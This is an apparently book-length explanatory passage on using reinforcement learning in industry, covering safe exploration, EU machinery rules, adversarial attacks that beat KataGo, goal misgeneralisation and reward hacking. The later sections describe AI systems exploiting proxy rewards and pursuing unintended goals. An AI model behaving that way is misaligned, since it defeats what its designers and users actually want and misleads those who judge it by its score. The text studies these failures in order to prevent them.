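The square root is 0.5 when the robot succeeds half the time, 0.3 when it succeeds 90% of the time and 0 when it always fails. The robot therefore gets most of its practice in moderately difficult situations. In chess, AlphaZero got this kind of practice by playing an opponent that was always at its own level.

Training covered about 65 years of robot time, but took only 410 hours of GPU time, spread over several GPUs. The team compared one policy for all 20 tasks with 20 separate policies, and tried adding rewards for reaching the part and aligning it correctly:

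| Success rate in training | One policy for all tasks | 20 separate policies |
|---|---|---|
| Success-or-failure reward | 98.2% | 81.4% |
| Added rewards for progress | 17.8% | 78.3% |

Three of the separate policies succeeded at most 0.3% of the time, mainly because they couldn't reliably pick up the smallest parts. The shared policy learned these tasks too, presumably using skills it had learned from larger parts. The added rewards made the shared policy much worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these rewards encourage different partial solutions for different parts, whereas success is defined the same way for all of them.

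The robot discovered some methods that nobody had specified. For example, when it has gripped a peg in the middle, it drops the peg and picks it up again near one end, so that enough of the peg sticks out to go all the way into the hole. It turns the smallest nut by tapping it repeatedly on one side.

The team also trained policies to assemble several parts in one run, in any order, and rewarded them only when all the parts were in place. The success rate fell from 99% for one part to 84% for ten. A 98.3% success rate on each part would produce about the same drop, so even a very low failure rate per part adds up over a long task. At 84%, a factory would have to finish or repair about one board in six.

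The 98.2% success rate covers all starting situations, including those in which the part is almost in place, so it is not the success rate for a loose part. The comparisons are only between learned policies and don't include the custom fixtures and carefully programmed movements that factories normally use.

Zhang and colleagues have not yet tried AlphaNIST on a physical robot. In the simulator, the policy receives the exact shape and position of every part, while a real robot would have to estimate these from camera images, with errors and delays. Small errors in the simulated friction could also matter a lot when a nut has to catch the thread of a bolt. The team did limit the simulated arm to the speeds and forces of the real one, and earlier assembly policies trained with similar precautions worked on the same model of robot. For its planned tests on a real board, the team intends to use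 sensor data and randomise contact forces and delays.

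## Keeping trial and error within safe limits

AlphaZero could lose games without causing any damage, but a program that learns on a working plant can wreck a machine or injure someone by trying an action with unknown results. *Safe exploration* is the problem of learning by trial and error without causing such accidents. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out that almost any physical system can damage itself or its surroundings, so safety limits matter during learning as well as afterwards.

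### Why a penalty for accidents is not enough

Subtracting a large penalty from the reward whenever there is an accident does not prevent the first accidents, because the program has to have them before it can learn from the penalty.

Suppose running a pump at high speed adds 1 per hour to a program's reward, but causes an accident once in 1,000 hours on average. If the penalty for an accident is 10,000, accidents reduce the reward by an average of 10 per hour, so high speed is a bad choice. But a program that tries high speed for 100 hours has a 90% chance of seeing no accident, in which case it will rate high speed as the better choice. It will probably then run the pump fast until an accident happens, even if the penalty is raised to a million, because the penalty has no effect before the first accident.

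Old records are little help because they contain very few breaches of safety limits. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues add that operators often take the limits for granted and never write them down. A simulator can reproduce accidents safely, but only the kinds its designers thought of. Some of the maintenance studies penalised the probability of a failure, which requires a model that already includes that probability.

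The size of the penalty is also hard to choose. If it is too small, the reward gained outweighs the penalty for accidents, as with the six bearings, but an excessive penalty may make leaving the machine switched off the best policy.

### Limiting the average

A *constrained Markov decision process* keeps the damage separate from the reward. Each step has a reward and a cost, such as 1 for every breach of a temperature limit, and the program has to

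maximise the expected total reward, subject to: expected total cost ≤ d

The designer chooses d, the most cost that is acceptable on average. The usual way to solve the problem is to give the cost a price λ, called a *Lagrange multiplier*, and to maximise

R − λ(C − d)

R and C are the expected reward and cost. After each round of training, the program adjusts the price using a small step size η:

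λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

The price rises when the cost is over the limit and falls when it is under, so nobody has to guess the right penalty.

For example, a press might earn 8 per shift at normal speed and 10 at high speed, but overheat in 10% of its high-speed shifts. If the limit d is 0.02 overheatings per shift, the best policy is to use high speed in a fifth of the shifts, which earns 8.4 on average. High speed earns an extra 2 but incurs an average penalty of 0.1λ, so the two speeds are equally good at λ = 20. If λ is lower, the program always uses high speed and overheats the press five times as often as the limit allows, and if λ is higher, it never uses high speed. As λ moves up and down around 20, the program can switch back and forth between these two policies, one too risky and the other too cautious.

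Such swings occur in practice too. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that most of the algorithms it compared struggled to stay consistently safe, because training oscillated near the limit. Its own method, IP3O, was tested on simulated robots that move near boundaries or gather objects, and had negligible violations in all but one task. However, these tests allowed a total cost of up to 25, so a robot with a cost of 24 counted as safe.

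A limit on the average can also hide a serious danger. Suppose a plant allows one breach per 100 runs, and one run in 100 begins with cold equipment:

| | Share of runs | Chance of a breach | Breaches per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal start | 99% | 0.05% | 0.05 |
| Cold start | 1% | 90% | 0.90 |
| All runs | 100% | | 0.95 |

This policy satisfies the limit, although nine out of ten cold starts end in a breach. This can happen without a training error, because if breaches are most profitable during cold starts, the optimal policy will use nearly all the permitted breaches there. Engineers can set a separate limit for cold starts, but only if they know that cold starts matter. The program would also need about 10,000 runs to encounter 100 cold starts.

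Breaches can also cluster within a run. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues found that, on the pole-and-cart task, a program that ignored the limits had more breaches while the cart was swinging back and forth. In earlier work, they recommended counting breaches of each limit separately, during and after training.

This method requires a measurable cost and a value for d, but no model of the machine. Its guarantee covers only the average cost of the finished policy, and only if training has found a solution. Many programs of this kind break the limits during training, so it is natural to train them in a simulator.

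*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) shows what constraints can achieve there. The study ran its trained policy on 5,000 simulated robots for ten seconds each, on easy terrain. No robot broke any of the hard limits. The soft limits, which the policy may exceed at times, also made a large difference:

| Share of time beyond the limit | Trained with all constraints | Trained without soft constraints |
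|---|---|---|
| Knee torque | 0.006% | 13.92% |
| Joint deviation | 6.45% | 38.60% |

### Replacing dangerous actions

A *shield*, or *safety filter*, checks each action before the machine carries it out and replaces it if it is unsafe. The rules of chess give AlphaZero a perfect filter of this kind for illegal moves.

A filter for a machine must check that each action it approves will leave a safe action available afterwards. Suppose a robot arm is 30 cm from a wall and moving towards it at 1 metre per second. Its brakes slow it by 2 metres per second every second, so it needs 25 cm to stop. If it carries on for another tenth of a second, it will be 20 cm from the wall. It won't have touched anything, but it will no longer be able to stop in time.

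A safety filter needs a list of the dangerous states and a model of the machine, or at least a limit on how wrong the model can be. If a robot arm's brakes are half as strong as the model assumes, an arm that starts braking 25 cm from a wall hits it at 0.7 metres per second. A filter designed for the weaker brakes would start braking at 50 cm, which is safe in both cases but slows the arm over a larger area.

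If the model and the sensors are accurate, the guarantee covers every action, including those during training. It doesn't cover dangers that nobody specified. For example, a filter that prevents collisions will not stop the arm from dropping a heavy part on someone's foot.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues cite methods with a safety layer that learned a task without any violations during training, but such safeguards often slow learning. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines ATACOM, a filter that needs only simple matrix calculations, and finds that it hampers exploration, especially early in training. The paper proposes changing an action only when the robot is moving towards a limit. Learning is even harder if the program has to estimate the limits from data, because errors in those estimates may restrict exploration further.

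A program can also come to rely on the filter. The quickest way to reach a point near the wall may be to move at full speed and let the filter brake. The emergency system then becomes part of normal operation, and a single fault in it causes a crash. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues therefore want the learned controller to account for the limits itself, even when a separate watchdog can intervene.

### Learning around a trusted controller

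Most plants already have a working controller, even if it isn't very efficient. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) use such a controller as a fallback. Their program, SOOPER, explores new actions but hands control to the fallback before the risk gets too high.

At each step t, SOOPER considers an action a in state s and carries it out only if

cost so far + γᵗ Q(s,a) < d

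Q is a cautious estimate of the cost still to come if the program takes this action and the fallback then takes over. SOOPER calculates it with a group of neural networks and, much as BCOOLER did when cooling buildings, counts disagreement among them against an action, here by adding a surcharge. Leaving out discounting, the decisions might look like this with a limit of 10:

| Proposed action | Cost so far | Predicted further cost | Surcharge | Total | Decision |
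|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 | Carry it out |
| Unfamiliar | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 | Use the fallback |

As SOOPER collects more data, it penalises the unfamiliar action less and may eventually allow it. The program therefore starts out behaving much like the old controller and gradually widens the range of actions it can try.

The program does its riskier practice inside its learned model. A simulated run ends as soon as the fallback would have to take over, and the program receives a cautious estimate of the reward the fallback would have earned. It gains nothing by relying on the fallback if it can safely do better itself, which reduces the carelessness that a filter can cause.

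Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within d in every episode. The proof has demanding conditions. The system's true behaviour must lie within the program's range of plausible behaviours, and the designers must know how sharply the system can respond to a small change. The fallback must also be at least as safe as the best permissible policy from every state. An old controller may not meet this last condition, because it may never have dealt with the situations a learner gets into.

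The guarantee again applies to an average, so it doesn't rule out a bad episode. Wendl and colleagues leave to future work limits on particular states and systems that can't return to a starting position after each attempt, which include many continuously running plants.

In five simulated tasks, the team trained a cautious policy under one set of physical conditions and then let SOOPER continue learning under another. SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout training on all five tasks. None of the other methods that did so clearly outperformed it.

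The team then tried SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The car made 60 decisions a second, with delays in both its steering and its position measurements. Its fallback came from a simulator. SOOPER eventually earned about twice as much reward as the fallback and kept the cost within the limit throughout. This is good evidence that the method can work outside a simulator, but the published curves are averages over five training runs, so one run could have exceeded the limit without the average showing it. A failure in this test would also have cost much less to repair than one at a chemical plant.

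Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, handle uncertainty differently. Their program draws a number of models that fit the data so far and requires its behaviour to satisfy the limits in all of them. Drawing more models makes it less likely to miss a danger. If 5% of the plausible models would reveal a danger, ten random draws have a 60% chance of including none of them, while 100 draws have a 0.6% chance. The team proved that, under certain conditions, the program is safe throughout learning with high probability, and also tested it on real robots.

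### Asking a person first

The simplest safeguard is to have a person approve every action, as ENEOS did at first. This requires no model of the plant, but the reviewer has to be able to recognise a dangerous action, and the process has to be slow enough to allow time for the review.

The ENEOS column needed about 96 decisions a day, few enough for an operator to approve each one. The race car needs more than five million in a day of continuous driving. For a machine that fast, a person can approve only a general plan or a range of settings, and another safeguard has to check the individual actions.

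A reviewer's approval does not mathematically guarantee that a proposal is safe. If a reviewer catches 99% of dangerous proposals and the program makes 1,000 of them during training, about ten will get through. Reviewers may also become less attentive when nearly every proposal is harmless. But a reviewer who rejects everything unfamiliar will stop the program from finding anything new, just as a cautious chess teacher might have vetoed some of AlphaZero's best sacrifices.

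### How safe is safe enough?

IEC 61508, the general engineering standard for systems that protect people from machines, grades a safety function by how rarely it fails dangerously. For a function that works continuously, the lowest grade requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours on average, and the next grade requires fewer than one per million hours.

Tests alone can hardly show that a learned policy meets even the lowest safety grade. To be 95% confident that it does, a manufacturer would need about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, of operation without a dangerous failure. The 5,000 simulated lunar robots ran for a total of 14 hours. They never breached a hard limit, but that result is compatible with a true rate of about one breach every five hours.

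Engineers can estimate the failure rate of a conventional safety device, such as a switch that cuts the power at a certain temperature, from its parts. A large neural network can't be divided into parts in this way. A common arrangement is therefore to let the learned program control the process while a simple, separate device can always override it, as at the ENEOS plant.

### EU rules for safety functions that learn

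European law also distinguishes between a program that runs a machine and one that protects people from it. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will replace the machinery directive on 20 January 2027. It defines a safety function as a function meant to eliminate or reduce a risk, and whose failure could increase that risk. A camera system that stops a saw when a hand comes too close has a safety function, but a program that adjusts the saw's cutting speed to save energy usually doesn't.

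The strictest assessment procedure applies to safety functions that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an independent body must assess these functions, so the manufacturer can't certify them itself. For a complete machine, the procedure covers only the learning safety system. A company that builds a machine for its own use also counts as a manufacturer.

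The Machinery Regulation also sets requirements for the control systems of self-evolving machines that operate with some autonomy:

- The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- People must be able to correct it at all times to keep it safe.
- Software-based safety systems must record data on their safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.

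The manufacturer has to fix the limits of the safety functions in advance, allowing for how the machine's behaviour is likely to change. The machine may keep learning, but neither it nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including during the learning phase. These requirements resemble a shield more than a constrained decision process, because they restrict what the machine may do at any time, and keeping risk low on average is not enough to meet them. If the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, however, the manufacturer only has to come as close to it as possible.

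The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a network that stops learning before the machine is sold. Intertek (2025), a product certification company, describes an interpretation under which it does, because the network's behaviour evolved during training. Most safety functions based on machine learning would then need an independent assessment. That would suit a certification company, but the argument has some merit, since a network can be just as unpredictable after its training has stopped.

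The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for "high-risk" systems, which can include AI used as a safety component. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. AI used only to optimise performance or for convenience no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. This excludes most scheduling programs, but a program that saves fuel in a furnace could still count if a wrong setting might injure someone.

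The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties and changed how they apply to machinery. To avoid two overlapping sets of rules, the European Commission must write the relevant AI Act requirements into the Machinery Regulation. As of December 2026, the main dates are:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including independent assessment of self-evolving safety functions |
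| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's duties for high-risk AI in other regulated products; deadline for the equivalent machinery rules |

In principle, a manufacturer will then need only one assessment for a machine with a learned safety function. EUROGIP, a French workplace safety body, cautions that the practical effect depends on what the Commission puts into the new machinery rules.

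## Situations the training never covered

A safety filter can stop a learned program from doing damage, but it can't make the program competent in situations it has never practised. AlphaZero trains only on positions from its own games. As the network improves, both sides stop playing moves it rates poorly, so the positions that follow those moves disappear from the training data. Random noise brings some of them back, but it will almost never produce a strategy that takes 50 strange moves to set up.

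The network can badly misjudge such positions without losing many training games as a result. In *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 discussion on the forum LessWrong, KataGo's developer Wu estimated that large rings of connected stones whose survival is in doubt occur in fewer than one game in 1,000. If KataGo lost every one of those games, its win rate would fall by less than 0.1 percentage points, so a high average win rate does not limit how badly a program can do in the worst case.

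### An attacker trained to beat KataGo

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes a program trained only to beat KataGo. The program learned much as AlphaZero does, except that its opponent was a fixed copy of KataGo. It trained only on its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. Its search took KataGo's replies from KataGo's network. The team therefore needed to run KataGo, which anyone can download, but did not use the network's internal weights.

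The team started the attacker against an early version of KataGo that it could beat. Whenever the attacker was winning often enough, the team moved on to stronger versions, and then to longer searches.

The first attacker used only 0.13% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo's own training. It tricked KataGo, playing without search, into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The team then prohibited KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and trained another attacker. This one used 14% of KataGo's computing power and found a more serious weakness. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. It also works without the ban on early passing:

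| KataGo's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

More search helps KataGo, but it is not a practical defence. A few hundred simulations are enough to make it stronger than any human, whereas 10 million take over an hour per move on good home hardware.

For most of a typical lost game, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 99%. Often the estimate fell only one move before KataGo lost the ring. An alarm based on this estimate would have gone off too late.

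The attacker loses to amateur Go players. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned its strategy by studying its games, then used the strategy without a computer's help to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone.

Other people have used the strategy against several other Go programs. The attacker itself, without further training, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs shouldn't win any games against programs that strong.

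### Why KataGo misjudges rings

In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by filling all the empty points next to it, called its *liberties*. Wu's explanation in 2023 was that KataGo's network had learned a faulty way of counting them. KataGo used a *convolutional* network, in which each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. A natural way for such a network to count is to pass running totals from stone to stone. This works for a group shaped like a line or a tree, but in a ring the totals can travel round and include the same liberties again, so a group with five liberties may appear to have ten.

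Correct counting would require the network to track which liberties it had already included. That is harder to learn and makes no difference in more than 99.9% of games. Wu was over 70% confident that this combination of network design and rare examples was the main cause. In support, he pointed out that KataGo's misjudgements disappeared when someone edited a position to break the ring but left the other features intact.

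Later evidence counts against the first half of this explanation. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a Go program with a *transformer*, a type of network that can relate distant points on the board directly. The program reached professional level but had the same weakness. The original attacker, which had never played it before, won 2.5% of their games when the new program used 512 simulations. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the most likely remaining cause, because facing an opponent that plays the same way does little to make a program explore.

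### How far the defences helped

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with a ring already under attack, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker soon lost all 50 test games against a version trained this way, which used only 32 simulations per move. But after about 50% more training, the attacker won 47% of its games against the same version using 4,096 simulations per move.

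Tseng and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo and tested two defences of their own. One was their transformer. The other was an arms race of nine rounds, in which KataGo trained against the latest attacker until it stopped improving, and the attacker then trained against the new KataGo. They trained or retrained attackers for every defended program:

| Defended program | Attacker's win rate at 65,536 simulations |
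|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Transformer | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, the team's 2024 summary. The table can't show that KataGo became easier to beat between December and May, because the team used a different attacker each time.

By the end of the arms race, KataGo beat all the attackers from earlier rounds, and a fresh attacker won 81% of games when KataGo ran 512 simulations but only 4% when it ran 4,096. However, the final attacker from the arms race still worked against long searches. Its rings differed from earlier ones in ways that would hardly matter to a human player. Finding new attacks also took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them, which limited the number of rounds.

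Most Go rule sets forbid a player to recreate an earlier position of the whole board, and one new attack exploited this ban instead of using rings. The attacker set up situations in which KataGo gave away two stones and then needed to recapture one, which the ban prevented. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 simulations, but it worked less well against longer searches.

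Wu replied on LessWrong, where the team had also posted *Beyond the Board*. He explained that rings can differ in size, in the number of liberties, in whether the stones inside can survive, and in many other ways. Self-play explores this kind of variety reasonably well in ordinary fights, but rings are too rare for it to do the same. Each attacker probably exploits only one or two of the many flaws, so repairing those leaves the others in place. As for the two-stone trick, the rule on repetition almost never affects the best move, and KataGo's predictions for these positions stayed the same when he changed the rule.

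A better network architecture may still help. Ju, Wu and colleagues alternated convolutional and transformer layers in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025). In games starting from 24 positions with rings, their network lost 24% of the time to the original attacker, compared with 70% for a purely convolutional network. But they did not retrain the attacker against the new network, the step that broke the earlier defences. Both networks had also learned from human games instead of self-play.

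According to KataGo's website, self-play training was still running in 2026, and a new, very strong network was added in April. The latest version that Tseng and colleagues tested dates from May 2024. KataGo's greater strength since then is not evidence that the weakness has gone, because earlier versions had it even though they were already far stronger than any human.

A match in July 2026 illustrates the difference between average and worst-case strength. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1, but he started each game with a two-stone advantage. He also had five hours of thinking time in the deciding game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move. The Hong Kong business newspaper 信報財經新聞 described that game as a quiet contest for territory (*AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金*, 2026). Playing ordinary Go, the best human needed two extra stones, whereas Pelrine could give KataGo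 nine and still win.

### A maze with the gaps moved

A trained program can also fail without an opponent, because its surroundings have changed. In *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, Tamassia and Böhmer (2025) trained AlphaZero to cross an 8 × 8 maze from the top left corner to the bottom right. Two horizontal walls cross the maze, each with one gap. One training maze had the upper gap on the left and the lower gap on the right, and the other had the sides reversed. They trained a separate program on each maze and then moved one or both gaps.

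During the test, the search had a correct model of the changed maze, and only the network was out of date. AlphaZero still did badly when both gaps had switched sides, and allowing it many more simulations hardly helped.

This happens because the network's old values keep drawing the search back to the closed gap. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, discounted by 5% per move, and bumping into a wall has no penalty beyond the move it uses. Suppose the program stands where a gap used to be, and the network gives that square a value V. Bumping into the wall leaves the program on the same square one move later, for an estimated value of 0.95V. A step sideways also takes a move and leads to a square that the network rates 5% lower because it used to be further from the goal. Its estimated value is therefore only about 0.90V, so bumping looks better.

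If the new gap is six squares away, walking there has an estimated value of 0.54V, which is less than the estimate for bumping into the wall 11 times in a row. 375 sequences of bumps and steps towards the new gap have higher estimates than the walk, and the search can easily use up its simulations on these before it examines any path through the gap. Bertsekas's result that a long enough look-ahead makes up for any starting guess still holds in principle, but the length needed may be far beyond a practical search.

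Tamassia and Böhmer made three changes to the search:

- **Greedy selection.** They set the exploration constant c to zero, so the search always follows the branch with the highest average value. More exploration might seem the natural response to a changed maze, but it spreads the simulations over many short branches. A narrower, deeper tree discovers sooner that a route is blocked.
- **Reuse of the tree.** After each real move, the program keeps the part of the tree that starts from its new position, where standard AlphaZero implementations start again. The tree can therefore grow deeper from move to move.
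- **Blocking loops.** The search deletes any branch that returns to a square already on its path. A bump leads back to the same square, so the search has to try somewhere new.

With all three, the program found nearly optimal routes in every changed maze, even with few simulations. Standard AlphaZero did better in some mazes when it ignored the network's priors but kept its values, though it remained far behind.

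The researchers then removed one change at a time in the two mazes with a reversed route. Restoring exploration hurt mainly when there were few simulations. Starting a new tree after every move hurt more, although this effect also shrank as the number of simulations grew. Without loop blocking, the program almost never reached the goal, however many simulations it ran. Even a tree of 512 positions stayed on the wrong side of the wall. But loop blocking is not enough, since each change alone brought only a modest benefit.

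These mazes were very simple. The program could see everything, every move had a predictable result, and the maze stayed the same throughout each test. Loops are harder to define when the state consists of continuous measurements such as temperature, which almost never return to exactly the same value. Tamassia and Böhmer suggest treating sufficiently similar states as the same, but someone would have to choose how similar. In a factory, blocking loops could also rule out sensible actions, such as waiting for a delivery or retrying a machine that sometimes fails to start. And if conditions keep changing, a search tree kept from earlier moves may be out of date.

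### Keeping the skill but pursuing the wrong goal

The program in the maze still had the right goal but could no longer reach it. *Goal misgeneralisation* is a different failure, in which a system keeps its skill in new conditions but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the program still avoided the obstacles expertly, but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. The designers had specified the correct reward, but getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in every training level, so training favored neither goal.

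*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if a planner has the wrong idea of what is valuable, giving it a more accurate model of the world can produce worse results, because it then pursues the wrong goal more competently.

More varied training can help, as it did in the CoinRun study. But rare exceptions have little effect on the average reward, so a program may not learn from them. If the coin is away from the right-hand end in only 1% of levels, a program that always runs to the right can still earn 99% of the possible reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found that programs trained on randomised grid worlds still pursued the wrong goal.

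Training was more reliable when it concentrated on situations with high *regret*, the difference between the best possible reward and the reward the program earned. In the example, regret is zero in 99% of levels and as large as possible in the other 1%, so training would concentrate on that 1%, which are the levels that separate the two goals. The paper proves that a program that comes close to minimising its worst regret cannot have this problem, although the training methods tested did not always find such a program.

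### What to test when a factory changes

The same kinds of failure could occur in a factory, though none of these experiments involved one. Suppose a scheduling program plans well except when a certain part arrives late, and then the work takes five extra hours. If that happens on one day in 1,000, the average loss is 18 seconds a day, and nobody will notice. If the company switches to a supplier that is late one day in five, the average loss rises to an hour a day, even though the program hasn't changed.

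A new, faster machine could cause the problem seen in the maze. If engineers update the simulator but keep the old network, the search may keep favouring routes through the machine that used to be the fastest. Goal misgeneralisation could arise if all urgent orders in the training data came from one customer. The program might learn to put that customer first, and would then neglect urgent orders from anyone else.

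Testing the program on randomly chosen days from the same records would probably miss all three problems, because those days have the same suppliers, machines and customers as the training data. A better test leaves a whole product family or supplier out of training and then measures performance on it. Engineers can check whether the program learned the wrong goal by separating things that always occurred together in training, for instance by giving the usual customer's urgent orders to another customer.

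Engineers can test whether the network is outdated by changing one machine in the simulator and running the search with ten times as many simulations. If the schedule hardly improves, but a constraint solver or a search without the network finds a much better one, the network is probably steering the search away from better schedules.

The attacks on KataGo suggest that engineers could automate the search for a scheduler's weaknesses. A second program could vary orders, breakdowns and delivery times in the simulator to find where the scheduler does worst relative to a good solver on the same problem. This comparison is more informative than the scheduler's result alone, because some days are bad for any scheduler. After retraining the scheduler, engineers should search again, because the defended versions of KataGo beat old attacks but still lost to new ones.

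A factory usually has no opponent trying to exploit the program's weaknesses, so rare ones may matter less there than in Go. But tests in a simulator miss whatever the simulator leaves out, so the factory also needs a rule for when to switch to a fallback controller. KataGo was confident in positions it was losing, which is a reason not to base that rule only on the program's own predictions. A simple alternative is to use the fallback controller for any product, supplier or machine that was absent from the training data until engineers have tested the program on it.

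## Strategies that score well but are not what was wanted

When AlphaZero wins a game of chess, its designers get what they wanted, because the aim of chess is to win. A factory manager wants something much harder to write down, such as a plant that makes good products for years without injuring anyone or wearing out early. Any score for a program that runs the plant is only a stand-in, or *proxy*, for that goal.

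*Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way the designer did not intend. One of the maintenance programs in Hitachi's study did this by letting all six bearings fail because that cost least. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions a boat in a racing game that went in circles collecting bonus points and never followed the course. Universities have also done it by rejecting their best-qualified applicants to look more selective and improve their ratings.

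Unlike goal misgeneralisation, reward hacking requires no error in learning, so a better learner may do more of it.

### A breakdown after the last day

Suppose a program runs a machine that makes 100 units a day, and the program is scored on the machine's output over 90 days. At the start, it can have the machine serviced, which reduces output by 200 units. If it skips the service, there is a 50% chance of a breakdown after day 90 that reduces output by 1,000 units.

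| | Score over 90 days | Expected loss afterwards | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service the machine | 8,800 | 0 | 8,800 |
| Skip the service | 9,000 | 500 | 8,500 |

Skipping the service gains 200 units on the score but loses 300 overall. More search would not help, because skipping is the best plan under this score. A better model of the machine would not help either. Even a program that could predict the breakdown to the hour would skip the service, because nothing after day 90 counts toward the score. Chess does not have this problem, because nothing that happens after checkmate matters.

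The company could score a longer period, but the program would then wait longer for feedback, and the same problem would arise at the end of that period. A better solution is to subtract a penalty for the machine's condition at the end, although engineers can only penalise problems they have thought of. The penalty doesn't have to be accurate. Any penalty above 200 units for an unserviced machine makes servicing the better choice, so engineers only need to estimate that the chance of a breakdown is more than 20%.

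### When can a proxy mislead?

Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Let J₁(π) be the total reward expected from a policy π under one reward function, and J₂(π) the total under another. The two reward functions are *hackable* if the program could adopt some pair of policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

At least one change of policy looks like an improvement by one measure but makes things worse by the other. Replacing "service" with "skip" in the example above is one such change.

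Their main illustration is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values each clean room by some amount, and the robot's reward is a simplified version of these values:

| Owner's values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Robot's reward | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the robot prefers the attic alone to the other two rooms |
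| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the robot prefers attic and bedroom to the kitchen alone |

Leaving out one room does no harm, but leaving out two does. The last two rows have the same robot reward and differ only in the owner's opinion of the kitchen. It is hard to tell whether a simplified reward is safe by looking at it.

Even the first row is safe only if the robot always or never cleans each room, rather than cleaning it with some probability. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, earns a reward of 0.5 and is worth 0.5 to the owner. Cleaning the attic 40% of the time and the kitchen every time is worth 1.4 to the owner but earns a reward of only 0.4, so the reward favours the worse policy.

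Skalse and colleagues proved that if a program may choose any probabilities for its actions, a proxy is unhackable (no change of policy raises the proxy reward while lowering the true one) only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equally good. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so unless the two sets of weights agree about every possible change, some small shift in these frequencies raises one sum and lowers the other. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy doesn't avoid the problem. With a finite list of policies, an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward always exists, although it may not be useful.

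This result is less alarming than it sounds, because the definition is very strict and counts a disagreement of any size, in either direction. A dishwashing robot's reward is hackable partly because it gives no credit for solving climate change, which nobody expects the robot to do. Even when a reward is hackable, a program may not find a hack. Skalse and colleagues conclude from the theorem that developers should limit either the available policies or the amount of optimisation, and should use a learned reward to produce a policy in a controlled setting, then check the policy before using it.

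*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition that is easier to apply. It starts from a base policy, under which the proxy and the true reward tend to rise and fall together. Reward hacking occurs when a program optimises the proxy but gets a lower true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than the earlier one. A program that skips a machine's service is hacking if the plant currently services the machine, because the expected total falls from 8,800 to 8,500, but not if the plant never serviced it, because the program then does no worse than before. A factory can usually use its existing controller as the base policy, but it still has to measure the true reward.

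### Stronger optimisers find more loopholes

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested nine flawed proxy rewards in simulations of road traffic, an epidemic, insulin treatment and an Atari game. They trained neural networks of different sizes on each proxy and then measured the true reward. In five of the nine cases, the larger networks scored better on the proxy but worse on the true reward.

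The proxies had three kinds of flaw:

| Flaw | How it might look in a factory | Cases where the true reward fell |
|---|---|---|
| Right quantities, wrong weights | Too small a penalty for late orders | 1 of 4 |
| A different quantity for the same idea | Hours of machine use in place of finished orders | 3 of 4 |
| Measuring only part of the system | Output of one department | 1 of 1 |

Nine cases are too few to say which flaw is most dangerous in general, but most of the wrong weights did no harm, which is mildly reassuring.

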